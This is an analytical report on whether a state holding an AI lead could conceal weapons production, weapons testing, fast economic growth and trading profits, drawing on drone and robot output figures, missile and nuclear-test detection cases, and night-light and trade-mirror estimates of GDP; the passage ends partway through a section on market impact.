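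The paper's estimate that batteries for a billion drones would take 5 percent of China's annual output looks too low. It puts the need at 0.25 terawatt-hours, so China would have to make 5 terawatt-hours a year. At 60 kilowatt-hours each, all 24 million electric cars that Chinese buyers had bought by 2024 hold about 1.4 terawatt-hours. The assembly estimate is more plausible. A drone has about ten parts and a car has 30,000, so by the paper's numbers a billion drones would take about 3 percent of American car assembly, rather than the paper's 1 percent. The share would be smaller in China, which has a larger car industry.

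Feldmann and Keselman count plastics, motors, batteries, circuit boards, cameras and assembly, but leave out explosives. If each drone carried half a kilogram, a billion drones a year would need 500,000 tons, 25 times the TNT required for the European Union's target of two million shells. Civilian factories can't supply that, and in the Second World War conversion helped less with munitions than with any other goods. Ukraine's current rate of ten million drones a year would need only 5,000 tons, so the supply of explosives is a much tighter limit on making a billion drones than on making ten million.

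The drones also need pilots. Flying a billion drones a year means flying 2.7 million a day, which would take 270,000 trained pilots if each could fly ten a day. An AI lead could change this requirement more than any other on the list. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Hosford, 2026) reports that the state-owned company CETC says one person can control a swarm of 96 drones. If each operator launched one such swarm a day, about 28,000 operators would be enough.

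Guidance and secure communications are harder to get from civilian suppliers, because few civilian products have to work while an enemy jams them. More demanding weapons also need engines and large warheads. Ukraine was making drones at a rate of 10 million a year, but the maker of its Neptune cruise missile expected to build fewer than 1,000 in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's defense industry has likely hit a ceiling, industry officials tell WSJ*). Military certification takes time too, though a government at war can waive much of it.

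### Robots and ships

Chinese companies made 95 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, and Chinese customers bought about 78 percent, according to the research firm IDC, cited in Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The exact number shipped is unknown. The table combines IDC's figure with counts from Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) and Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

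| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide |
| A Chinese industry alliance | More than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone |
| A Chinese industry committee | More than 40,000 from China alone |

Some of the disagreement probably comes from different definitions of a humanoid. But the highest figure is twice the lowest even though companies advertise these products and want people to count them. If the Chinese army had quietly taken 5,000 of them, none of these totals would show it.

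Five thousand humanoids would make a weak army, though. Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026). The robots are also not yet very capable. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people.

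The case that humanoid production could serve as a military reserve rests on a shared supply chain. RUSI's commentary predicts that four-legged robots, aircraft and boats will do the fighting, and argues that they may use the same actuators, batteries and sensors as humanoids. In February a state-linked Chinese company exhibited a robot dog carrying four anti-tank missiles. The Chinese army has tested robot dogs from Unitree, a leading humanoid maker, for carrying supplies, scouting and guarding bases, but their combat role is still limited, according to The Wire China's *Why Washington Needs a Robotics Strategy* (2026).

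China's robot industry still depends on some imported parts. Stanciuc (2026), in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*, reports that more than half of the hundred main suppliers of robot parts are Chinese. But The Wire China lists precision gears, advanced motors and high-performance ball screws among the parts that China still buys abroad, and Cheung (2025) adds AI processors. Losing access to these imports would slow a switch to military robots, unless China had stockpiled them.

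An army can use merchant ships immediately, but merchant shipyards need time to start producing warships. A car ferry can carry armored vehicles as soon as the government requisitions it, and China has had standards since 2015 for building some types of merchant ship to suit military use. Chinese yards also build more than half of the world's merchant tonnage. But a yard that switches from tankers to destroyers needs radars, missiles and specialized fitters, and the hulls would sit in the open for months, as the hull of the aircraft carrier Fujian did.

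### Signs of a switch

Products that have hardly any civilian customers are a good early sign of military production. At Chinese trade exhibitions, Hosford found radar-absorbing coatings for drones, which crop-spraying drones don't need, as well as data links with a range of 100 kilometers and a camera module marketed for "AI visual strike". These products are good evidence that their makers want military customers, but a small company hoping for a contract may exhibit something the army never orders.

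A lack of ordinary customers is much weaker evidence of hidden military production when an industry is young. About 69 percent of the humanoid robots that IDC counted in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibitions and government data centers. A secret military reserve might produce this pattern, but so would any subsidized product that doesn't work very well yet. The share was 83.8 percent a year earlier, and the fall suggests that ordinary demand is growing.

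Reserve contracts and military specifications can identify the factories that would switch to military production, sometimes years ahead. In the United States, a House committee has publicly proposed a Civil Reserve Manufacturing Network of companies ready to turn to defense work, though Wanek considers its $131 million budget far too small. China brings commercial technology firms into military supply through certification schemes and procurement platforms, where outsiders can sometimes find a company's name. These sources don't show when a government intends to use the reserve.

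Orders are better evidence of timing. In 2025 a Chinese company revealed that it had orders for almost a million attack drones for delivery by 2026, according to DroneXL (2025). A million drones need several million motors, so many suppliers would have heard about the orders even if the company had kept quiet.

Exercises with civilian ships are easy to observe, because merchant ships normally broadcast their positions. The Chinese army has repeatedly practiced loading vehicles onto car ferries. Each exercise makes the ferries more useful in a war and makes the next gathering of ferries look routine. Many ferries leaving their commercial routes at once, with no announced exercise, would be more alarming.

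New explosives and warhead plants are probably the strongest physical sign of military production. They need blast walls and wide spacing, which satellites can see, and they have fewer civilian uses than a motor factory. But they don't have to be near the drone factory, since soldiers can attach the charges shortly before launch. An analyst who looked for munitions plants only next to civilian ones would miss those built elsewhere.

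### How much warning remains

Detroit's conversion in 1942 was obvious because it took over an entire industry and car sales collapsed. A switch to small drones could be much harder to notice. Even if it used 3 percent of a country's car assembly capacity, an analyst would see little change in car sales.

When a country can convert existing factories, outsiders may get little warning even if they detect the conversion quickly. Suppose a country needs three months to convert its drone factories to military production, and outsiders notice after one month. They have two months' warning before the first deliveries. If the country instead had to spend two years building new factories, and outsiders found them after six months, they would have 18 months' warning.

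The country also has a reason to wait before switching to weapons production. Ukraine has cut drone innovation cycles to weeks, according to RUSI's commentary, so a secret stockpile could be out of date before anyone used it. A government that trusts its factories to switch quickly can prepare largely through ordinary business, such as selling camera drones, and order weapons only when it expects to need them.

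A lead in AI could shorten the conversion further. Defense One's *Could this breakthrough in robot manufacturing reshape warfare?* (2025) reports that most factory robots can perform only a set number of rigid movements and are hard to adapt to new tasks. It describes an early effort to develop robots that perceive what they are doing and learn new skills. If new software were enough to switch such robots to a different product, a plant might need little of the retooling that lost Detroit months of production. Feldmann and Keselman imagine the same flexibility in the drone itself, which could spray crops one week and, after a firmware update, serve as a weapon the next.

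Latent capacity can therefore hide a government's intention for years, but it does little to hide large-scale production once factories switch to making weapons. It mainly shortens the warning time, perhaps to weeks for small drones if the government already has the explosives. Missiles and warships need specialized plants, which would still give months or years of warning. A rival worried about a sudden switch would learn more from watching stocks of explosives and warheads than from counting drone factories.

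## Can a new weapon be fielded without visible testing?

A state has little reason to produce a new weapon until it knows that the weapon works, and armies normally find that out by testing it. Engineers use tests to find design faults and measure how often the weapon fails. Soldiers need practice with it, and commanders are reluctant to base a war plan on a weapon they have never seen work. A state that wants to surprise its rivals must hide this testing and training or skip some of it.

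Measuring reliability takes the most tests. If a missile works 90 percent of the time and its failures are independent, the chance of 29 successes in a row is 0.9^29, or 4.7 percent. Engineers who have seen 29 successes and no failures can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the missile is at least 90 percent reliable. In general:

tests needed = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability), rounded up

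A single failure makes the same claim much more expensive.

| Reliability claimed, with 95 percent confidence | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 5 | 8 |
| 80 percent | 14 | 22 |
| 90 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 99 percent | 299 | 473 |

A country could not launch 29 long-range missiles unnoticed, but it might settle for fewer tests and lower reliability. Six successes in a row support a claim of about 61 percent reliability. If a commander aims two such missiles at each target, at least one will work about 85 percent of the time, unless a shared design fault makes both fail.

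### What a test gives away

A large missile is hard to test secretly because its exhaust is hot enough for infrared satellites to detect from 36,000 kilometers away. The United States has operated such satellites since the early 1970s. A missile under test also usually radios measurements to its engineers, and encryption hides the content of these signals but not their existence. Before a launch, governments normally warn aircraft and ships away from areas where rocket stages may fall, and anyone can map these warnings to estimate the missile's direction and range. Sometimes governments also notify each other directly. Kristensen and colleagues report that China notified the United States and France before it fired an intercontinental missile from Hainan in September 2024, but not Japan or the Philippines, which are much closer.

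The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO, 2026) has a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions, and 307 of its 337 planned facilities are certified. The facilities monitor the ground, oceans and air for shock waves. They also sample the air for radioactive material, which is the best proof that an explosion was nuclear.

The public sees much less of a missile launch than governments do. On July 27, 2021, China launched a rocket carrying a hypersonic glider, a vehicle that steers through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. It flew about 40,000 kilometers around the world in more than 100 minutes and came down in China, according to a Pentagon report quoted in TWZ's *More Details On China’s Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*. The public learned of it from the Financial Times on October 16, 81 days later. The newspaper's sources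 were in US intelligence (Bugos, 2021, *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says*), so the US government already knew, probably from the day of the launch.

The one public clue had been a gap in launch numbers. Michigan Public's *Behind murky claim of a new hypersonic missile test* (2021) recounts that China's rocket academy announced the 77th launch of its Long March 2C in July and the 79th in late August, with no 78th in between. Anyone who noticed the gap could have inferred a secret launch, but not its purpose. Even after the newspaper report, China maintained that it had tested a reusable spacecraft. The glider reportedly missed its target by about two dozen miles, and CSIS's *China Tests Orbital Hypersonic Weapon* mentions a second test on August 13. Two flights, one of them a miss, are far too few to show that a weapon is reliable, so rivals learned of this one early in its development.

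### Seven years of night flights

An aircraft is easier to test in secret because it has no rocket plume and can stay over its owner's territory. The F-117, an American attack aircraft designed to evade radar, first flew on June 18, 1981, and entered service in October 1983, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Lockheed F-117A Nighthawk*. The Pentagon did not confirm that it existed until November 1988, five years after it entered service.

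Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993) describes how the Air Force kept the F-117 secret. Pilots flew it only at night, from a remote base in Nevada. Their unit also had A-7s, an older attack aircraft, and the first recruits were told they would be testing electronics for the A-7. Even the pilots' families didn't know what they flew.

Details of the F-117 began to reach the public well before the Pentagon confirmed the aircraft existed. In July 1986 one crashed near Bakersfield, California. The Washington Post soon reported that about fifty stealth aircraft were ready for combat, roughly twice the real number, and the Sacramento Bee described the base. If public detection is dated to those reports, it came about five years after the first flight and less than three years after the aircraft entered service.

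Commercial satellites would make this secrecy harder to keep today. The Air Force turned a largely abandoned airfield into a busy base with new dormitories, and analysts would probably notice such construction within months. They might still not learn what was in the hangars if the aircraft came out only after dark.

### The alleged test of June 22, 2020

In February 2026 the US State Department accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon more than five years earlier. The department alleged that China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). A US official said the alleged test took place at 9:18 GMT and had a magnitude of 2.75. China called the accusation "completely groundless".

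The CTBTO confirmed that its stations had recorded two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart. It can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tons of TNT or more, but these events were far smaller, so it could not determine their cause. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese think tank JIIA, notes that the estimated locations are well over 100 kilometers from the Lop Nur test site, although such weak events are hard to locate precisely.

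NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors nuclear tests, found a signal with strong compression waves and weaker shear waves, as an explosion would produce. But the signal was faint, and NORSAR had data from only one station. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that a natural event could still have caused the signal.

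*An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) indicates how common such small events are. The CTBTO's official bulletin lists only one event for June 21 to 23 in an area around Lop Nur about the size of France, and that one was too strong to be the alleged test. Kitov searched the same recordings for signals resembling those of past events in the area, a method that can detect much weaker events. The software found 30, though no analyst has reviewed them. Two thirds occurred between 6:00 and 15:00 GMT, which suggests mining and other industry.

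About ten events occur each day, so an analyst who looks for a small tremor on a given date will nearly always find one. A match to the minute would be stronger evidence if the Americans had learned the time from another source, such as a spy. But they also gave a magnitude, so they probably took both the time and the magnitude from a seismic record.

None of this rules out a test. A 2012 study by the US National Academies, cited by Liang, found that decoupling in rock like that at Lop Nur can make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. A 300-ton test would then look like one of 8 to 15 tons. Seismologists may still be able to detect explosions that small at a known test site, because they can compare the signals with recordings of earlier tests.

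Decoupling also leaves other signs. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1,000-ton explosion takes a cavity about 20 meters in radius. Workers would have to remove some 33,500 cubic meters of rock, or about 90,000 tons. Radioactive gas could escape through cracks. Kristensen and colleagues report that satellite images of Lop Nur show at least one new tunnel, drill rigs and piles of excavated rock, but they do not consider this proof that China plans to test. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found that the images it examined neither support nor disprove the accusation.

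An inspection might settle the matter, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force, and it still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported that in October 2026 the United States was pushing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites.

A country that conducted such small tests undetected would learn something useful but limited. The National Academies judged that explosions below 100 tons help with safety and with simple low-yield bombs, while those between 100 and 1,000 tons could help improve warhead designs and check some new ones.

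### Prototypes at Jilantai

If a weapon needs new buildings, their construction can reveal it before any launch. At Jilantai, the desert base where China's rocket force trains, work on what was probably a first experimental silo began in 2016, and work on four more followed from June 2018. The Federation of American Scientists described the four in a September 2019 article, which showed that China was developing a new kind of silo. Construction at Yumen, the first of the large silo fields, began half a year later.

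The prototypes did not show how many silos China would build. In early 2021, when Jilantai had 16 silos, the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* suggested that a couple of new clusters might follow elsewhere. By then, China had been working for almost a year at Yumen, which would have 120 silos.

Analysts can also overlook new construction at a base they know well. In July 2026 a US Air Force research institute described two structures at Jilantai with sliding roofs about 20 meters long. A satellite had photographed the excavation in September 2022, almost four years earlier, and the outside looked nearly finished by late 2023 (Trevithick 2026, *Mysterious Rectangle ‘Silos’ Spotted At Sprawling Chinese Missile Test Base*). The structures seem too shallow for intercontinental missiles. The institute's analyst thinks each could launch several shorter-range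 missiles, but they could also be for missile defense or experiments. Outsiders would probably learn more from a test launch at one of them than from another year of pictures.

### How much testing could AI replace?

Nuclear weapons provide the best argument that simulation can replace live tests. The United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992 and for decades afterward certified its warheads using computer models and experiments too small to start a self-sustaining chain reaction. AI could extend this approach to other weapons by screening thousands of designs in software, extracting more from old test data, and choosing the most informative experiments. Engineers can do much of the remaining work on the ground, for example by running a motor on a stand or feeding simulated sensor readings to a guidance computer.

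Using proven parts also reduces the amount of testing a new weapon needs. The F-117 had engines from the F/A-18 fighter, a flight-control computer from the F-16 and brakes from a Gulfstream business jet. With good enough models and proven parts, a state might fly a new missile three times instead of twenty, and rivals would have far fewer chances to study it.

Developers have to check a model against real data, and a simulation can only reveal faults that its model allows for. The first production F-117 crashed on takeoff in 1982 because of a mix-up in its pitch and yaw controls. A perfect simulation of the design would have missed this fault, which was in the aircraft and not its design. Similarly, a model of the silos at Yumen would have shown the lids opening, but US intelligence reported that some of the real lids did not work properly.

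The data are scarcest for the most unusual weapons. Wind tunnels can reproduce a hypersonic glider's highest speeds only for fractions of a second. Kristensen and colleagues think that China could build new warheads without nuclear tests by using an explosive package it has already tested, but that significantly different designs would probably need new explosions. Even US models for detecting decoupled tests need real data. In September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel, partly to check these models, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). AI would therefore probably save more tests on improved versions of existing weapons than on radically new ones, which a state would most want to keep secret.

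### Weapons that can be tested indoors

Software for small drones is much easier to test secretly than a missile. Engineers can run it in simulation, then fly real drones in a large hall and jam their radios in a shielded room. Showing 99 percent reliability takes 299 flights without a failure. At ten minutes each, the flights take about 50 hours in total, so ten drones could finish in a day. The result applies only to conditions in the hall. Testing in wind and rain or over long distances requires outdoor flights, though a few drones over a field look much like those of a hobby club or a crop-spraying company.

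Cyber tools may need no outdoor tests. A team can buy the equipment its target uses, build a copy of the target's network and attack the copy as often as it likes. But the copy has to match the real network, and the team may have to spy on the target to learn how that network is set up. The team could then be discovered while gathering this information, before it uses the tool.

An AI lead especially helps with both kinds of weapon because the models can write the software, run the tests and fix the faults inside an existing data center, where outsiders can't see what the chips are used for.

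### Bases, training and users

A weapon that has passed its tests still needs people who can use and maintain it. About 2,500 people worked at the F-117's base, or about 42 for each of the 59 aircraft Lockheed eventually built. Most of them flew in on passenger jets on Monday mornings and went home on Friday afternoons. Many people at the airfield near Las Vegas where they boarded knew what the jets were for, and thousands of relatives knew not to ask questions.

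These people kept the secret well, but training still exposed it. The F-117 had no simulator and no two-seat version, so pilots had to learn in the real aircraft. A second F-117 crashed in October 1987, and one of the unit's A-7s crashed soon afterward. Reporters found that the A-7's pilot belonged to the same unit as the pilot killed in 1986, which helped outside experts work out what the A-7s were for. Better simulators could move much of this training indoors, but mechanics would still need real aircraft to work on.

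An army that already owns 100,000 ordinary drones could keep the software for a new capability on a server and install it the night before an attack. No soldier would have practiced with it, so this would work best if the drones did most of the flying themselves. A cyber tool might need only a few dozen operators and no base of its own. Their commanders would have to decide how far to trust a weapon that had never been used outside a laboratory.

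## Can a government hide unusually fast economic growth?

An economic boom is harder to hide than an aircraft in a hangar, because millions of people take part in it. But nobody can see a country's total output directly. The usual measure is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, and the country's own government publishes the figure. A government could try to hide a boom by publishing a lower number.

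Economists have several ways to estimate growth without trusting the official figure. They developed most of these methods to catch governments that exaggerate, so they know much more about exaggerated growth than about hidden growth.

### Measuring growth from space

Places usually get brighter at night as they get richer. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, compared satellite measurements of night light with official GDP in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. Their basic equation is

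growth in GDP = ψ × growth in light + error

after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for changes that affect all of them in the same year. They estimated ψ at 0.28, so 1 percent more light went with about 0.28 percent more GDP. For changes over 13 years, ψ was 0.32. Light explained only 21 percent of the variation in the yearly data and 28 percent in the long-run data.

In low- and middle-income countries, light and income seem to grow at about the same rate. ψ is low because light is such a noisy measure that the best guess of a country's growth should move only about a third as much as its lights do. For countries with poor statistics, Henderson and colleagues recommend a weighted average of the official figure and the light-based one. Myanmar reported growth of 10 percent a year between 1992–93 and 2005–06, while its lights implied 3.3 percent, and the weighted average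 is 6.5 percent.

Martinez (2017), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used night lights to look for false reporting. He combined data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with Freedom House's ratings of political freedom. For the same growth in light, autocracies reported more GDP growth than democracies did. Using democracies as the baseline, he estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so that a true rate of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. Magee and Doces (2015), in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, had put the overstatement at 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year, which is about the same for a country growing by 1.5 to 4 percent.

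GDP might outpace light in autocracies because their economies are different, not because anybody is lying. Making more steel, for example, produces more visible light than writing more software. Henderson and colleagues also found weak evidence that the same growth in light goes with less GDP growth in rich countries, most of which are democracies. Martinez checked various measures of economic structure and development, and according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, they do not explain the gap. The timing of the gap is stronger evidence of manipulation, since differences in industry are unlikely to follow elections. An earlier version of his paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, reports that the gap widens in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid.

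The other objection concerns the sensors. Martinez's data came from US military weather satellites whose brightness scale stops at 63, so the data can't show any further brightening in a city center that has reached 63. *Place-Based Policy from Space* (2026) adds that these satellites have no on-board calibration and blur the light. Regan (2025) corrected for several of these faults in a series covering 1992 to 2023, and the corrected series predicts local development in poor regions better than the raw data does.

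Even with better sensors, satellite measurements of night-time light can miss economic growth. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, point out that the newer satellites pass over at 1:30 a.m., long after most evening business has ended, and that total light in the United States is falling while GDP grows. In American counties, they found that GDP growth followed the spread of lit areas and was almost unrelated to their brightness. A boom in office work in a city that is already lit could therefore add very little light. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026), which compared five countries, found that the relation between light and GDP also differs by country and by the size of the area measured.

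### What trading partners record

A country in a boom usually imports more, and its trading partners record the same goods as exports. If the government underreports its imports to hide the boom, an analyst can compare its figures with the partners' total exports to it. This check, called a trade mirror, also works for the country's own exports, which its partners record as imports.

Two countries' records of the same trade rarely match, even when everyone reports honestly. Exporters normally value goods at the port of departure, while importers usually add freight and insurance, so a shipment the exporter records as $100 million might be $106 million in the importer's records. Re-exports cause bigger mismatches. Japan may record a Japanese-made machine sold through Hong Kong as an export to Hong Kong, while China records it as an import from Japan. Smuggling creates a gap if a trader declares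 goods to only one of the two customs offices, but not if the trader deceives both. Because some of these gaps are permanent, a sudden change in the gap is better evidence of false reporting than the size of the gap.

Mark Kruger, an economist in Shanghai, tested China's growth figures against its trading partners' records in Yicai's *Can We Really Believe China's GDP Numbers?* (2025). He combined the imports from China recorded by 102 countries, the exports to China recorded by 94 countries, and a private survey of some 650 Chinese service companies. He estimated how these had moved with official growth from 2012 to 2023, then used that relationship to predict growth over the next six quarters. He predicted 5.7 percent a year, while the official figure was 5.1 percent, so he found no sign that the official figures exaggerated growth.

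Kruger's test is weaker than it looks because he calibrated it on official growth. If China had overstated its growth by two points every year since 2012, his prediction would also be two points too high. The test can therefore show only whether the overstatement got worse after 2023. Partners' records don't settle even that question. Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) interprets them as a sign that China overstated its growth in early 2025, a period Kruger also covered.

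### Electricity, freight and loans

Electricity use is another proxy for GDP. Among the countries with data, Henderson and colleagues found that it predicted GDP about as well as light did, and that using both improved the prediction only slightly.

The best-known composite index is named after Li Keqiang, later China's premier. In 2007 he suggested watching industrial electricity use, rail freight and bank loans instead of GDP. CSIS's *Measurement Muddle* gives the standard weights:

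index growth = 0.40 × electricity + 0.25 × rail freight + 0.35 × bank loans

The index leaves out services, which now make up a larger share of China's economy than industry does. If AI raised the output of banks, hospitals and software firms by 10 percent without more electricity, freight or lending, the index would not rise. All three inputs are also official statistics, and an economist told CSIS that any index gets manipulated once it becomes popular.

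### China in 2025

China's economy officially grew by 5.0 percent in 2025, matching the government's target of "about 5 percent". The World Bank estimated 4.9 percent, according to Business Recorder's *World Bank says China's economy stayed firm in third quarter* (2025). BOFIT, a research institute at the Bank of Finland, put growth about one percentage point below the official figure in *Weekly Review 4/2026* (2026). The research firm Rhodium Group gave the lowest estimate, 2.5 to 3.0 percent (Rosen, Wright and colleagues, 2025, *China's Economy*).

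BOFIT and Rhodium agree that exports were strong, household demand was weak, property was in a deep slump and the second half was worse than the first. Rhodium even thinks trade contributed slightly more to growth than the government reported.

| Contribution to growth, percentage points | Official, January to September 2025 | Rhodium, full year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Household and government consumption | 2.8 | 2.0 |
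| Investment | 0.9 | −1.2 to −0.7 |
| Net exports | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Total growth | 5.2 | 2.5 to 3.0 |

Most of the gap is in investment. Official data show that fixed investment, such as buildings and machinery, was 11 percent lower between July and November than a year earlier. Yet the GDP figures show investment adding to growth in the third quarter, which Rosen and colleagues say "makes no sense". Two factors partly explain the discrepancy. GDP counts unsold goods as investment, and BOFIT notes that firms often build up such stocks when demand is weak. Construction and machinery also got cheaper. In Yicai's *Is the Chinese Economy Running Out of Gas?* (2025), fixed investment for the first nine months fell slightly in money terms but rose by an estimated 1.8 percent after adjusting for prices. Rosen and colleagues accept that the two official series measure different things but doubt that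 this explains the whole discrepancy.

The price adjustment matters for the whole economy, because growth figures are supposed to measure quantities:

real growth ≈ growth in money terms − change in prices

Official figures show that China's GDP grew by 3.7 percent in the third quarter of 2025 before adjusting for price changes and 4.8 percent after, which implies that prices fell by about 1 percent. BOFIT accepts the unadjusted figure but recalculates the price change in seven ways, using two approaches described in *Weekly Review 44/2025* (2025). One approach gave average real growth of 3.5 percent, which implies that prices rose slightly, and the other gave 5.7 percent, which implies that they fell by almost 2 percent. Both start from published Chinese data, so more than two percentage points of growth depended on how the economists measured prices. For example, Chinese buyers bought 14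 percent more cars that quarter but paid the same total, so economists have to decide whether the cars were cheaper or of lower quality.

Rhodium's estimate is lower mainly because Rhodium rejects the official investment figures, while BOFIT accepts the official figure for nominal GDP and so can't detect whether that total is false. Rhodium's estimate depends on its judgment of how far investment fell. That judgment could be off by a point or more, since Rhodium expected the official fixed-investment data to be unreliable too.

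A growth figure that exactly matches the government's target looks suspicious but isn't necessarily false. The economist Michael Pettis argues that China's government can reach almost any growth target by spending more on infrastructure, according to China Economic Review's *Numbers numbers …* (2026). On this view, the figure reflects construction that took place, even if nobody needed what was built.

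### Pretending to be poorer

A state hiding an AI boom would have to understate its growth, whereas most governments suspected of manipulating their figures overstate it. The closest precedent for understatement comes from foreign aid. Since 1987, a country's access to cheap loans and grants from the World Bank's International Development Association has depended partly on whether its income per person is below a limit. Galiani, Knack and colleagues (2016) found in *The Effect of Aid on Growth* that aid falls by about 59 percent as a share of national income after a country crosses the limit. A government just above the limit therefore has a strong reason to report slightly lower income.

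Kerner, Jerven and Beatty's *Does it pay to be poor?* (2017) looked for signs that countries underreported incomes near the limit. It found a pattern consistent with this, but only among countries that depended on aid, and the result was somewhat sensitive to which countries were included. The pattern appeared in figures from old printed editions of the World Bank's atlas but not in the revised data now online. So some governments may have understated their incomes for a while, but later revisions seem to have removed most or all of the effect. A government trying to hide a boom would have to falsify the revisions too.

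One economist told CSIS that China smooths its reported growth, overstating it in weak periods and understating it in strong ones. If this is right, China's statisticians already have practice at hiding some growth in good years, though presumably only small amounts.

Night lights can suggest that a country grew faster than it reported, but these estimates can mislead. Burundi reported that its economy shrank by 0.7 percent a year between 1992–93 and 2005–06, while Henderson and colleagues estimated from its lights that it grew by 2.9 percent a year. But their equation gives about 2.8 percent for a country whose lights didn't change, so Burundi's estimate mostly reflects what was typical elsewhere. Burundi also had a civil war for much of that time, which is a better explanation for bad statistics than hidden growth.

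### How big a boom could stay hidden

The figures in Henderson and colleagues' paper allow a rough estimate of how much growth a government in a low- or middle-income country could hide. Among countries with the same true income growth, light growth varied with a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points a year over 13 years. If an analyst becomes suspicious at two standard deviations, light would have to grow about 5.5 points a year faster than reported income implies. Each point of hidden growth adds about 1.15 points of light growth, so the government would have to hide nearly 5 points a year to be noticed. After 13 years, its economy would be more than 80 percent larger than it admitted.

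This calculation uses data from the old satellites and assumes that the boom produces as much light as ordinary growth. The newer sensors should do better in a country that is building new cities, but would do worse in one like the United States, where even normal growth no longer brings more light.

Over shorter periods, the spread between estimates gives some idea of the error. For the second quarter of 2026, BOFIT's *Weekly Review 30/2026* (2026) gives an average growth estimate of 3.1 percent and a range of 1.2 to 4.7, compared with an official 4.3 percent. With a range that wide, an acceleration of one or two points could easily go unnoticed. An acceleration of five points should stand out, but only if the underlying data have not been falsified. A government that understated nominal GDP would lower BOFIT's estimates as well as its own figure.

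The longer a government hides fast growth, the more numbers it has to falsify. If an economy grows by 10 percent a year and the government reports 5, the economy is 5 percent larger than reported after one year and 26 percent larger after five. People earn and spend the extra income, so the government also has to understate wages, tax receipts, bank deposits and imports. One economist interviewed by CSIS doubted that Chinese statisticians have the skills to "massage everything in the data". AI could make falsification easier by generating a full set of consistent false accounts, though it could not change trading partners' records.

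A government could more simply stop publishing statistics. China has already withdrawn some, including data on the output of individual firms, and suspended others. Outsiders would notice a missing series but couldn't tell whether the government was hiding a boom or a slump, because governments also withhold bad news.

### Growth that leaves little light or freight

The visibility of an AI boom depends heavily on what it produces. A boom in robots and factory goods needs electricity, materials and freight, and some of the inputs would show up in trade records, as some inputs to weapons do. A boom in software and services needs much less of these. It would use data centers, but outsiders usually can't tell what those are being used for. Night lights are an especially poor measure of rising incomes in places that are already developed. *Place-Based Policy from Space* cites Swedish data in which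 light was strongly related to population density and the number of businesses, but only weakly to wages and income.

Quality gains are the easiest kind of growth to hide, because even honest statisticians struggle to measure them. Suppose AI lets a hospital diagnose patients twice as accurately for the same fee. Spending stays the same, so the gain appears in GDP only if statisticians decide that the price of a good diagnosis has halved. A government could conceal such progress without publishing a false number by not adjusting its price indices for quality. GDP in any country may also miss most of the value of AI services that companies give away.

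Outsiders would have to look for the effects of the extra income. Richer households travel abroad and buy imported goods. Successful companies pay more to their staff and shareholders, and this may also move financial prices. A government could delay these effects by taxing the gains and spending them on its own projects. It could then hide several percentage points of growth for some years if the projects were also mostly software and research. If it spent the money on factories or weapons, satellites and trade records would probably reveal them well before anyone corrected the GDP figures.

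## How much could an AI earn from trading before others noticed?

Trading seems well suited to turning an AI lead into money unnoticed. It needs no factory and few staff, the models can run in an existing data center, and buyers and sellers on a stock exchange normally don't learn each other's names. The profits can pay for almost anything. However, every large order moves the price against the trader who places it, which limits how much even a perfect forecaster can earn.

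### What a large order costs

Market impact is the change in price that an order causes. A trader who expects a share to rise pushes up its price by buying it, and so earns less on each share. For large orders, the average impact follows the square-root law:

price movement = c × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

Daily volatility is the size of a typical day's price change, and c is a constant near 1. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. The trader pays for that larger move on four times as many shares, so the total cost is eight times as high.

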